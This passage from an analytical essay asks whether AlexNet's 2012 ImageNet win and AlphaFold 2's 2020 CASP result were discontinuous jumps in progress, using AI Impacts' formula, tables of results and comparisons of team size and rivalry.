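AlphaFold 2 was a much larger project. DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature* has 34 authors. They trained the network for about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip for neural networks, then fine-tuned it for about four more days. When DeepMind announced the result, it said this hardware was roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics cards. Eleven days on that many cards is 1,100 to 2,200 card-days, or about 80 to 160 times what AlexNet used. The cards of 2020 were also far faster than those of 2012, so the difference in computation was even larger.

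The comparison with AlphaFold 2's own rivals matters more for the hypothesis. The average research centre in CASP14 had three or four people, so DeepMind, with 34 authors, had about ten times as many. Some centres were certainly larger than average, and the 34 authors may not all have worked on the project full time. Even so, few if any academic laboratories in the contest can have had a comparable team.

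The concentrated-spending version also requires one team to outspend all its rivals combined. If all 34 authors were among the 350 people in CASP14, they were about 10% of the total. Whether DeepMind spent more than the rest combined then depends on how much time the other 316 people gave to the problem and how much each person cost.

Suppose DeepMind's 34 people worked full time and each cost twice as much as an academic, for a total of 68 academic salaries. If the other 316 people gave a fifth of their time to structure prediction, their work cost 63 salaries, and DeepMind slightly outspent everyone else combined. If they gave half their time, their work cost 158 salaries, and DeepMind accounted for only 30% of the total. Both fractions are plausible, so we can't tell from the staff numbers whether DeepMind outspent the others combined.

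DeepMind probably had an advantage in computing, but its size is unknown. CASP's statistics cover people, models and gigabytes of data, but not the processors each group used. A well-funded university could perhaps have paid for eleven days on 128 cores. But developing such a system takes many trial runs, and DeepMind has not published how many it made or what the project cost.

DeepMind's rivals reacted to its first entry. A 2024 study by Cavalli, cited in Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), found that prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after 2018. The new staff had at most two years to make a difference before CASP14.

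### Which version each case fits

AlexNet counts against the concentrated-spending version, since a small team with cheap hardware beat rivals that had at least as many people. If the field means the contest itself, AlexNet does not count against the few-competitors version, because there were only six teams. It also fits the little-effort version, since only 24 people competed.

CASP14 was nearly the opposite of ImageNet 2012. About 70 laboratories predicted structures, which counts against the claim that technological jumps need few competitors. CASP14 fits the claim that jumps need concentrated spending at least loosely, since DeepMind probably outspent each rival and may have outspent them all combined.

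The hypothesis in its combined form is harder to contradict, because only a case with many groups and no dominant spender would do so. ILSVRC had no dominant spender, but it was crowded only if we count the wider community of vision researchers. CASP14 was crowded, but whether it had a dominant spender depends on how we define "dominant". If DeepMind accounted for 30% of the effort, the other centres averaged less than 1% each. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably call that dominance, but a critic could point out that 70% of the effort was elsewhere.

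## Measuring the ImageNet jump

AlexNet lowered the best top-5 error by 9.4 percentage points in one round, the largest fall in the contest's history. The result came roughly three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. AlexNet's lead over the other 2012 teams was more unusual than its lead over the trend.

### The winning errors

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts the winning error of every round in rounded figures. The table below uses more precise figures from ImageNet's result pages and, for 2010, 2011 and 2014, from *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the slides that presented the 2015 winner. All the figures are for systems trained only on the contest's own images, and the margins come from unrounded scores where available. The last column shows how many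 times the error halved since the previous round.

| Year | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Winning margin (points) | Jump (points) | Jump (halvings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | – | – | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | 1.2 | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.58% | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.91 |
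| 2016 | 2.99% | 3.03% | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 2.48% | 0.23 | 0.7 | 0.41 |

AlexNet's error is sometimes given as 15.3% instead of 16.4% because the Toronto team submitted two entries. The team trained the 15.3% entry on additional images from ImageNet's full autumn 2011 release. The 16.4% entry used only the images that every team received, so 16.4% is the better figure for comparing methods. The extra images made little difference, eliminating about 7% of the errors.

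### The calculation in years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the group's usual formula to the first three rounds. The best error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, which sets the earlier rate, and by 9.4 points in the following year. On raw error, the discontinuity is

(25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

The formula assumes that error rates fall in a straight line, which they probably don't. A straight line through the first two rounds would reach zero by 2022 and then go negative. AI Impacts also points out that cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both remove one percentage point. The group therefore repeated the calculation on two other scales.

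One is the logarithm of the error, on which equal steps are equal proportional cuts. It suits a field where each year's work removes a similar fraction of the remaining mistakes:

log₂(25.8 / 16.4) / log₂(28.2 / 25.8) − 1 = 0.654 / 0.128 − 1 ≈ 4.1 years

The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels in the division.

The other is the reciprocal of the error, which is the average number of images per mistake. The 2010 winner made one mistake in every 3.55 images, the 2011 winner one in 3.88, and AlexNet one in 6.10:

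(6.10 − 3.88) / (3.88 − 3.55) − 1 = 2.22 / 0.33 − 1 ≈ 5.7 years

AlexNet was therefore about 3, 4 or 6 years ahead, depending on the scale. If we use the 15.3% entry instead, the figures are about 3, 5 and 7.

All of these are below ten years, but the ten-year threshold was harder to reach on some scales than on others. To be ten years ahead in 2012, a system needed to make eleven years of progress in one year. An error of 13.3% would have been enough on the reciprocal scale, and 9.7% on the logarithmic scale. On raw error, eleven years of progress is 26.4 points, but only 25.8 points remained. Even a perfect system would have fallen just short, so the raw figure of 2.9 years is very weak evidence about whether AlexNet was a discontinuity. The logarithmic figure seems the most useful of the three, partly because later progress was steadier on that scale. Between 2012 and 2015, the largest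 yearly step was about twice the smallest on the logarithmic scale, but about six times the smallest on the reciprocal scale.

### A trend drawn from two points

The two rounds before AlexNet give only one earlier step for comparison, so we can't tell how much the yearly steps normally varied. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The result is also very sensitive to the first point, the 2010 winner's error. If that had been 26.9% instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been ten years ahead on the logarithmic scale, enough to put it on AI Impacts' list of discontinuities.

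That first step also compares two different teams, NEC in 2010 and Xerox in 2011. Xerox finished behind NEC in 2010, so its own error must have fallen by more than 2.4 points. A trend based on teams that stayed in the contest would be steeper and make AlexNet look less surprising.

A change in the test, by contrast, suggests that the usual figures slightly understate the jump. For 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart. A joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA reported that better training had improved its results by about 2% over the previous year's method, presumably in percentage points. But its error in the contest was 27.1%, compared with 25.8% for Xerox's winning entry in 2011. If the two systems were otherwise alike, the 2011 winner would have had an error of about 29% on the new test, and AlexNet would be roughly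 4, 5 or 7 years ahead on the three scales. This is a rough estimate based on one team's remark.

The 2013 results allow a better check on the baseline, which otherwise rests on the single step from 2010 to 2011, because a few teams still entered systems without convolutional networks. The best of these came from the National University of Singapore and had an error of 22.4%, according to ImageNet. This is slightly above both projections from the 2010 and 2011 results, which are 21.6% with a logarithmic trend and 21.0% with a straight line. A baseline from 28.2% in 2010 to 22.4% in 2013 puts AlexNet about 4 to 6 years ahead. The check is imperfect because by 2013 many of the people who might have improved the older methods had moved to the new one.

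### Looking for a longer baseline

The older PASCAL VOC contest offers more years of data, but its results can't simply be placed in front of the ILSVRC series. PASCAL VOC had only 20 categories, and it scored systems by average precision, which is high when a system finds the right objects with few false alarms. The two contests' photographs are more comparable. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* found similar numbers of objects and similar amounts of clutter per image.

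Scores for finding objects in photographs can provide a separate measure of the same jump. Slides by Kaiming He and colleagues list such scores for PASCAL VOC's 2007 photographs. Systems with hand-designed features reached 34 out of 100, and a later system that used AlexNet to classify parts of each photograph reached 58. If the two results are one or two years apart, the 24-point gain was ten years ahead of the earlier trend only if progress had been slower than about 2 points a year. The slides don't include the earlier scores needed to check this. The 58-point system had also trained on ImageNet's photographs before PASCAL VOC's, so part of its gain came from more training data.

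The Singapore team links the two contests more directly. Its 2013 ImageNet entry extended the system that had won PASCAL VOC in 2012. Even after another year of work, its 22.4% error rate was over a third higher than AlexNet's. The ILSVRC teams had apparently not overlooked a better method from PASCAL VOC.

### The lead over the other teams

In 2012 the University of Tokyo came second with an error of 26.2%, so without AlexNet the contest's best result would have been slightly worse than in 2011. AlexNet won by 9.8 points, more than the 9.4-point improvement in the winning error since 2011, so it was responsible for the whole improvement. The other teams may have made some progress that didn't show because the test was harder, but at most a few points.

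The five rivals' best entries ranged from 26.2% to 34.5%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. AlexNet's margin over Tokyo was nearly three standard deviations. In the toy calculation, ten teams drawing from the same bell curve had a 1.1% chance of a margin above two standard deviations. The comparison is rough because there were so few rivals, but it is consistent with one team drawing from a different and better distribution.

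The lead was also broad. ImageNet found that AlexNet did better than Tokyo's system in nearly all categories. AlexNet's largest advantage was 52 percentage points of accuracy, on weasels, while Tokyo's largest was 6 points, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences. This result can't be explained by a lucky choice of categories or by sampling error, which is only about 0.1 points on 100,000 images.

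At the earlier rate of progress on the logarithmic scale, the runner-up would have needed about five years to match AlexNet. But in 2013, half of the 18 teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, and every team that did so used convolutional networks in at least part of its system.

### How quickly the method spread

One of six teams used convolutional networks in 2012, and at least 14 of 18 did a year later. ImageNet's list of 2013 entries includes results from teams that tried both approaches. Oxford's multi-layer system built on Fisher vectors had an error of 23.1%, its convolutional network modelled on AlexNet had 17.7%, and averaging the two gave 15.2%. The Singapore team's error fell from 22.4% with its older method to 13.0% when it added convolutional networks and a way of correcting the combined guesses. Tokyo stayed with Fisher vectors and dropped from second place in 2012 to fourteenth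 in 2013, although its error fell from 26.2% to 24.4%.

Copying the method was fairly easy. Berkeley's reproduction used one network, left out only a step that varied the colours of the training images, and reached 19.2%. The team released its code so that others could start from a working version.

Using the method well was harder. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company Orange used almost the same layer arrangement as AlexNet and trained for a week on one graphics card. Its error was 25.2%, worse than the best system without convolutional networks. Clarifai, the winner, had an error of 12.5% with a single network, before averaging several. Both teams had a published method to follow and similar hardware, but one made twice as many mistakes as the other. This partly supports Yudkowsky's view that a group can have a skill its rivals lack, although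 Clarifai's advantage over its strongest rivals was small.

### One jump or a faster trend

The 2012 result stands out on raw error, since no later round improved by more than 5 percentage points. On the logarithmic scale, it is the third largest of the seven steps. The error fell by 0.65 halvings in 2012, 0.49 in 2013, 0.80 in 2014 and 0.91 in 2015, an average of 0.71 a year. Between 2010 and 2011 it had fallen by only 0.13. AlexNet's step was therefore slightly smaller than the average for 2012 to 2015, and on this scale the error fell more than five times as fast in those four years as in the year before.

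The steps that followed were larger, but the formula gives them much smaller discontinuities because it compares each step with earlier progress. Measured against the average rate since 2010, the results of 2013, 2014 and 2015 were each less than one year ahead. Once the error had nearly halved several times, another halving was no longer surprising.

Compared with the rate of progress in the first two rounds, on a logarithmic scale, the contest was about 4 years ahead in 2012, 7 in 2013, 12 in 2014 and 18 in 2015. At the old rate, the 2015 error of 3.57% would have arrived around 2033. The contest was therefore more than ten years ahead of the old rate by 2014, although no single round was ten years ahead of its own trend. AI Impacts' measure is designed to detect sudden jumps and can miss a lasting change of speed, which may matter more in practice. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in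 land speed records. They show no discontinuity above ten years if we treat all the records as one straight-line trend, but progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year soon after the first jet-propelled car.

AlexNet probably doesn't explain all of the faster trend. AlexNet and the 2013 winner both had eight layers. According to He and colleagues, the two best systems of 2014 had 22 and 19 layers, and the 2015 winner had 152. Training such deep networks took new ideas, so the later gains did not follow automatically from the first. More people were also competing. Park and colleagues count 29 entries across all tasks in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 157 in 2015. As in the toy calculation, more entries alone tend to improve the best result.

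The slower progress of 2016 and 2017 is harder to interpret. Since 2015, winning systems had made fewer mistakes than the better of the trained annotators. Some of the remaining mistakes were probably on images with doubtful labels, where there was little room to improve.

### What happened to jumps as the contest filled up

Winning margins fell sharply as more teams entered the contest and adopted the same approach. In 2015 Microsoft's team beat the runner-up by 14 images out of 100,000, according to ImageNet. Each score has a sampling error of about 60 images, so this was effectively a tie. The margin was 40 images in 2016 and, according to ImageNet's results, 230 in 2017, still far below the 9,750 of 2012.

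The jumps themselves did not shrink in the same way. The 2015 round had both the largest proportional fall in error and the smallest winning margin. The few-competitors hypothesis predicts roughly this for a crowded field, where progress can be very fast but several teams reach similar results at about the same time.

The results of the contest's localisation task fit less well. In this task a system must name the object and draw a box that overlaps the correct box by at least half. Park and colleagues give winning errors of 43% in 2011, 34% in 2012, 30% in 2013 and 25% in 2014. In 2015 Microsoft's team cut the error to 9%. With the average progress from 2011 to 2014 as the earlier rate, the same formula puts the 2015 result about 2 years ahead on raw error, 5 on the logarithm and 12 on the reciprocal. Only the raw figure is smaller than AlexNet's, and the earlier rate is based on four data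 points instead of the two used for AlexNet.

ImageNet lists 23 teams in the combined classification and localisation results for 2015, though some made little or no attempt to draw boxes. The runner-up in localisation had a 12.3% error, so about two-thirds of the fall on the logarithmic scale would have happened without the winner. The 12-year figure also depends on the reciprocal scale, which makes steps look very large once errors are small. Even with those reservations, a jump about as large as AlexNet's took place in the same contest three years later, when the field was much more crowded and most teams used the same general method.

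## Measuring the CASP14 jump

AlphaFold 2 raised the best median score in free modelling by 28 points in one round, and it led its rivals by more than AlexNet led the other teams in 2012. Estimates of how far it was ahead of the trend depend mostly on which earlier rounds are used to set the trend. It was about one year ahead based on the two years just before, and several decades ahead based on the long period of slow progress before 2014.

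### The scores before 2020

Free modelling is the best category for judging progress in prediction, because teams have no known structure to copy from. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) describes the category's best average scores as basically flat for roughly ten years before CASP10 in 2012. The AI newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that no model had scored much above 40 before 2018.

In the table below, the medians from 2016 onwards come from *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021), and the averages come from the Protein Structure Prediction Center.

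| Round | Median of the best method | Average of the best models from any group |
|---|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP10 (2006–2012) | roughly flat, no higher than about 40 | – |
| CASP11 (2014) | slight rise, still no higher than about 40 | – |
| CASP12 (2016) | about 40 | 52.9 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 58.9 | 65.7 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87 | – |

The averages are higher than the medians because they take the best model of each protein, whichever group submitted it. With a hundred groups predicting, one often does well on a given protein by luck.

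AlQuraishi attributes the rise at CASP11 and CASP12 to co-evolutionary methods, which look for positions in a protein that change together. The gain at CASP11 was small because most of the free-modelling targets had few known relatives to compare. He estimates that scores rose by about as many points at CASP12 as at CASP13, although the CASP12 gain made few headlines.

A related CASP task, predicting which residues touch, shows the same break more clearly. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the precision of the best predictions stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014. The Protein Structure Prediction Center gives 27% for the best method of 2014, 47% for 2016 and 70% for 2018. Even if precision had crept up from 20% to 27% over those 14 years, the earlier rate was only half a point a year, and by AI Impacts' formula the 2016 result was

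(47 − 27) / 0.5 − 2 = 38 years

ahead of it. This happened two years before DeepMind entered, and 26 methods beat the best method of 2014, so no single group was responsible. The few-competitors hypothesis implies that a discontinuity of this size should be rare in such a crowded contest. However, a trend that is almost flat makes nearly any gain look enormous. Six points in two years would have been enough to reach the ten-year threshold.

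Template-based predictions also began improving faster. The Center reports that they improved twice as much between 2014 and 2018 as between 2004 and 2014, or five times as fast per year. After a flat decade, progress at CASP had sped up before either version of AlphaFold appeared.

### The margin in 2020

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87 in free modelling, up from the first AlphaFold's 68.5 and 58.9 two years earlier. The scores rose even though CASP's assessors judged the new targets the hardest so far, according to Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, an account by a doctoral student who attended the conference.

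CASP ranks groups by summed z-scores. For each scored unit, a group's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its model beats the average model. The Protein Structure Prediction Center lists these totals over 92 units:

| Group | Summed z-score | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 244.0 | 2.65 |
| BAKER | 90.8 | 0.99 |
| BAKER-experimental | 89.0 | 0.97 |

David Baker's laboratory took both second and third place, with scores fewer than 2 points apart. AlphaFold 2 was 153 points ahead of both. Z-scores compare a group only with the others in the same round, so they show how far ahead of the field AlphaFold 2 was but not how much the field had improved since 2018.

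The errors in ångströms are easier to interpret. DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, reprinted in HackerNoon's *AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy*, reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next best method. These errors are a kind of average distance between the predicted and measured positions of each residue's central carbon atom, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.85 to 1.16 and 2.7 to 4.0, are far apart. The runner-up's error was 2.9 times AlphaFold 2's, while the runner-up's error rate in ImageNet 2012 was 1.6 times AlexNet's.

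AlphaFold 2 led on almost every protein at CASP14. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher. At CASP13, the first AlphaFold had the best model for about a third of the targets, as AlQuraishi notes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*.

### The calculation in years

AI Impacts' list of case studies has no entry for AlphaFold, but we can apply the same formula. The best free-modelling median rose by 18.9 points between 2016 and 2018, or 9.45 a year, and then by 28.1 points between 2018 and 2020:

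(87 − 58.9) / 9.45 − 2 ≈ 1.0 year

So AlphaFold 2 was one year early by the standard of the previous round. The result is nearly the same for the averages of the best models from any group. These averages rose by 6.4 points a year from 2016 to 2018, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the best models of the hardest 2020 targets at about 85 on their trend line, which is again a year ahead.

The flat decade gives a very different result. If progress before 2014 was exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and the discontinuity has no limit, but a small positive rate is more realistic. We can also put an upper limit on the long-run rate. A largely random model scores about 20, so even if the best method of 1994 did no better, the median rose by only 20 points in the 22 years to 2016.

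| Earlier trend | Points per year | Discontinuity of AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat decade, if scores crept up by 5 points in 10 years | 0.5 | 54 years |
| 1994 to 2016 | at most 0.9 | at least 29 years |
| 1994 to 2018 | at most 1.6 | at least 15 years |
| 2012 to 2016, using AlQuraishi's estimate | about 5.3 | 3.4 years |
| 2016 to 2018 | 9.45 | 1.0 year |

The estimate for 2012 to 2016 is the least certain. AlQuraishi calculated that the first AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain of the two rounds before it, which implies that an ordinary round gained 18.9 / 1.8 = 10.5 points, or 5.3 points a year. But he used averages, and the table uses medians. That rate would also put the best method of 2012 at the level of random models, which seems too low. If that method's median was 30, the rate was 2.5 points a year and AlphaFold 2 was about 9 years ahead.

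The argument for a recent baseline is that the contest's rate of progress had clearly changed by 2016, and a forecaster in 2018 would have been wrong to ignore this. But the 2016–2018 rate comes from only two data points, as does the baseline for AlexNet. It also makes a ten-year discontinuity impossible, because at 9.45 points a year even a perfect score of 100 would have been only 2.3 years ahead of the trend.

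A more serious problem with using the 2016–2018 rate to test the few-competitors hypothesis is that DeepMind made that jump too. If one unusual competitor makes two large jumps in a row, using the first to set the trend makes the second look ordinary. The better comparison for this test is with the field as it would have been without DeepMind.

AlQuraishi's figures allow a rough version of this. He found that the runner-up at CASP13, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly one ordinary round's worth. At 5.3 points a year, the best median without DeepMind would have been about 50.5 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2's 87 was about 5 years ahead of that trend. At 2.5 points a year, it would have been about 45, and AlphaFold 2 was about 15 years ahead. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity falls between the two. This comparison probably uses about the right rate of progress for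 the field, but neither rate is known well enough to decide whether AlphaFold 2 meets the threshold.

### AlQuraishi's two verdicts

AlQuraishi had competed at CASP and wrote about both rounds within days of the conferences. He called the first AlphaFold's result "two CASPs in one" because the runner-up had made the progress he expected of the whole field, and DeepMind had added about the same amount again. By his figure of 1.8 rounds of progress, the first AlphaFold was 0.8 of a round ahead, or 1.6 years. He described this as an anomalous leap but warned readers to treat the comparison with great caution because it rested on so few rounds.

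AlQuraishi suspected that part of the gain would have come soon anyway. Jinbo Xu's group had better information about the distances between residues, and Zhang's group had a better program for turning such information into a structure. The two groups were competing and worked mostly in secret, but he thought that even without DeepMind someone might have combined their approaches by CASP14. Christiano expects a sudden improvement in this situation, because combining two known methods would have beaten the record.

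In 2018 AlQuraishi also forecast that if the new trend continued, the average free-modelling score might reach about 85 in two more rounds, by 2022, though he saw no strong reason to expect it to continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached that score in one round. He had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, about ten years away, but they came after two years.

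He therefore judged CASP14 very differently. He wrote that the first AlphaFold had stayed within the usual expectations of academic progress, only faster, and that he had never expected to see a scientific advance as rapid as the second. When he first heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of around 80. He rejected the popular comparison with ImageNet in 2012, which he considered incremental beside AlphaFold 2. He thought AlphaFold 2 was more like having the image recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

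By his expectations, AlphaFold 2 was roughly eight years early, a little below AI Impacts' threshold. Unlike a line through two points, a specialist's forecast takes account of what people in the field thought was still missing. But he first published the late-2020s date after the result was known, and people's memories of their own forecasts are not very reliable. The forecast is also one person's view, although the Oxford account describes similar surprise. Its author had chosen structure prediction for a doctorate, assuming a solution would take years.

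### What a score above 90 means

The formula weights every point of GDT_TS equally, but points near the top of the scale do not measure the same thing as points lower down. A model that scores 50 usually has the right overall fold, but much of its local detail is wrong. When a model scores 92, its remaining differences from the experimental structure may come from errors in the model, errors in the experiment, or real differences between the protein in a crystal and the protein in a cell.

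Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked for the causes of the remaining disagreement. Scores were lower where the X-ray data were less sharp, and lower still for structures from cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers photograph frozen molecules with an electron beam. Most free-modelling targets had these weaker kinds of data, while 90% of the easiest targets had sharp X-ray data. The best models' scores fell from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest, but the organisers could not tell how much of the drop came from harder predictions and how much from weaker experimental data.

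Predictions can also differ from experiments because molecules in a crystal press against their neighbours, which can bend the loops on their surfaces. Daniel Rigden, one of the CASP14 assessors, examined 105 residues in seven proteins where the best models differed from the experiment. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule, and their predicted positions were probably closer to the protein's natural shape than the measured ones.

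ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, shows how uncertain a single comparison can be. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on it, and the Oxford account at first listed a long loop as a clear mistake. An update ten days after the announcement added that another laboratory's structure of the same protein had the loop in a position similar to the predicted one.

These errors matter for the calculation because they decide how close to perfect AlphaFold 2 came. The logarithm and the reciprocal, which the AlexNet calculation also used, measure progress by how much error remains, and the remaining error depends on the highest score we think possible. The limit could be 100, the assessors' threshold for matching experiment (95) or the organisers' (about 90). With the 2016–2018 rate as the trend, the results are:

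| Highest possible score | Raw score | Logarithm of the remaining error | Reciprocal of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 year | 4.1 years | 12 years |
| 95 | 1.0 year | 5.2 years | 18 years |
| 90 | 1.0 year | 7.9 years | 48 years |

The reciprocal results are of little use because moving the limit by ten points quadruples them. With a limit of 90, AlphaFold 2 has only 3 points of error left in free modelling, and the reciprocal of so small a number is large. The logarithmic results vary less, from 4 to 8 years. With a limit of 100, the logarithm gives 4.1 years, the same as for AlexNet.

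### Objections to the result

The organisers' announcement that AI had solved the problem drew immediate objections, many of them to the word "solved". AlQuraishi used and defended the word, but partly wished nobody had used it, because it had mainly made people angry.

The most common objection was that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how it folds. This point appears in the Oxford account, and AlQuraishi agrees that the folding process remains an open scientific problem. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that the supposed need for a special folding pathway rests on a mistaken argument from 1968. That argument assumed that, without a pathway, a protein chain would have to search through an impossible number of shapes, but the chain is guided by the fall in its energy as it folds. They also point out that researchers have designed many working proteins without designing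 a pathway. Whoever is right, CASP never scored the folding process, so the objection does not reduce the jump.

Critics also pointed out that AlphaFold 2 needs the sequences of related proteins, which a folding protein does not have. In earlier rounds, accuracy on the hardest targets had fallen steeply when few related sequences were known, but at CASP14 it did not fall. In larger tests, DeepMind found lower accuracy with fewer than about 30 related sequences, though some predictions from a single sequence were still very good. Dependence on related sequences is a real limit for newly designed proteins, but it had restricted AlphaFold 2's rivals more.

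Helliwell, the crystallographer who doubted that a good backbone was enough, wanted someone to check the claim of experimental accuracy case by case and atom by atom. He also thought the achievement did not extend to proteins with several domains, the semi-independent parts of a long chain. The evidence partly addresses his concerns. Bouatta and colleagues report that with side chains included, half of AlphaFold 2's models had an error below 2.1 ångströms and three-quarters below 3. The organisers found that it predicted accurate shapes around zinc and haem, an iron-containing molecule, without placing either. But Bouatta and colleagues agree that arranging several domains correctly remained difficult.

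Helliwell added that nobody could yet estimate a model's accuracy without an experimental structure. But AlphaFold 2 did produce such estimates, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues scored them 0.91 out of a possible 1. These estimates matter to a biologist at least as much as a few points of GDT_TS, because a prediction is hard to use if you can't tell whether it is accurate.

Human help may also have raised AlphaFold 2's score, since DeepMind entered it in the category that allows intervention. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes what the team changed by hand. The largest case was an enzyme of 2,180 residues, from which CASP had taken nine targets. The automatic system, given the full sequence, averaged 76.7 on them, and the team raised this to 85.4 by predicting parts separately and feeding them back in as templates. An improved automatic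 version later reached 86.5. Changing the scores on nine of 92 units could not have moved the overall median very far, and the team submitted nearly all its other predictions without intervention.

The Oxford account raises the broader concern that the known structures used for training mostly come from proteins that crystallise easily. Bouatta and colleagues accept this and describe AlphaFold 2 as a predictor of the shape a protein takes under conditions in which it is likely to crystallise. They also say that CASP's targets are harder on average than a structure picked at random from the public database. So the scores probably do not exaggerate how well the program handles ordinary proteins, but they are weaker evidence of how well it handles flexible ones or those that work only in groups.

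### How long the lead lasted

Other groups also improved between 2018 and 2020. In *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) found that the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the first AlphaFold, the best method at CASP13 in 2018. Fully automatic servers, none of them DeepMind's, also matched the best CASP13 results. The first AlphaFold's lead therefore lasted less than two years, even though DeepMind did not publish the full details until many months after the 2018 conference.

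AlphaFold 2's lead disappeared at least as fast. Baker's group was the runner-up at CASP14, with nearly three times AlphaFold 2's error. Closing that gap would have taken several years at the field's earlier rate, but the group did it in less than one. In 2021 it released RoseTTAFold, a deep learning program, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that year that the group had reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's. The group had seen AlphaFold 2's result and heard an outline of its method at the conference, though AlQuraishi considered the outline almost empty of detail.

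This is hard to explain if DeepMind's advantage was mainly money or computing power, which Baker's group could not have acquired in a few months. It is easier to explain if the rivals had lacked the right ideas, or confidence that they would work. AlexNet lost its lead in the same way, when half of the next year's teams did better.

By the next CASP, DeepMind had published its method and released its code, so other groups could start from the winning program. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that most methods at CASP16 in 2024, especially the successful ones, contained some version of AlphaFold. The best single group on individual proteins was Yang-Server, which combined AlphaFold with careful multiple sequence alignments. It did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer system, run without additions.

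A public server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median as AlphaFold 3 in that round, although it failed badly on more proteins. The organisers think that most predictions now match the experimental structures as closely as experimental error allows, so the small margins at the top are weak evidence of whose method is better. A group with a much better idea for predicting single proteins could no longer demonstrate its advantage through GDT_TS.

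Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, had more room for improvement. DeepMind extended AlphaFold 2 to complexes with AlphaFold2-Multimer. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* gives a success rate of 31% for complexes at CASP14 and 90% at CASP15 in 2022, and credits the increase largely to groups that built AlphaFold2-Multimer into their own systems. An unmodified copy, entered for comparison, ranked 31st. According to *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server*, its summed z-score was 12.3, against 35.4 for the winner.

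The accuracy of predicted complexes had hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, so this was another large jump in a crowded contest. But this time dozens of groups started from the same published program, and 30 of them improved on it within one round. That part of the result fits the few-competitors hypothesis well, since competitors who shared an approach quickly found the improvements it allowed.

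At CASP16, DeepMind still led in placing small drug-like molecules in proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 on this task, and it comfortably beat every group that had entered. Deep learning had still not overtaken older methods for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, and almost all RNA predictions made without a known structure to copy from were poor. The organisers think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training.

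## How neglected AlexNet's method was

None of AlexNet's rivals in ILSVRC 2012 used a convolutional network. But the method was more than twenty years old, and a Swiss laboratory had been winning image recognition contests with it since May 2011.

### What the other teams did

Before AlexNet, leading ILSVRC systems processed photographs in stages, and people designed the first stage by hand. This stage described small patches of the image, usually with SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes across a patch. SIFT doesn't use the image labels, so it describes a patch of strawberry the same way whether the task is to recognise fruit or furniture.

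The next stage usually combined thousands of patch descriptions into a Fisher vector. To make one, a program first works out a set of typical patches from many images. For each typical patch, and for each number in a patch description, it then records how far the image's own patches differ from the typical one on average and how much they vary. With K typical patches and D numbers per description, the vector has

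length = 2 × K × D

entries, which is 32,768 if K is 256 and D is 64. The last stage was usually a linear classifier, which calculates a weighted sum for each category:

score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + b

Here the Fs are the entries of the Fisher vector, and the classifier learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled photographs. In slides for a talk, Yann LeCun (2013) calls this arrangement the mainstream of object recognition from 2006 to 2012. He had built some of the first convolutional networks, so he was hardly neutral, but the contest entries fit his description, since only their classifiers learned from the labels.

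According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, NEC's winning system in 2010 combined SIFT with a second hand-designed description of patches, Xerox's winning system in 2011 used a better way of compressing Fisher vectors, and Oxford's 2012 entry added colour statistics. Each team improved some stage of its system, but none let the labels influence how the system described a patch.

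### How AlexNet worked

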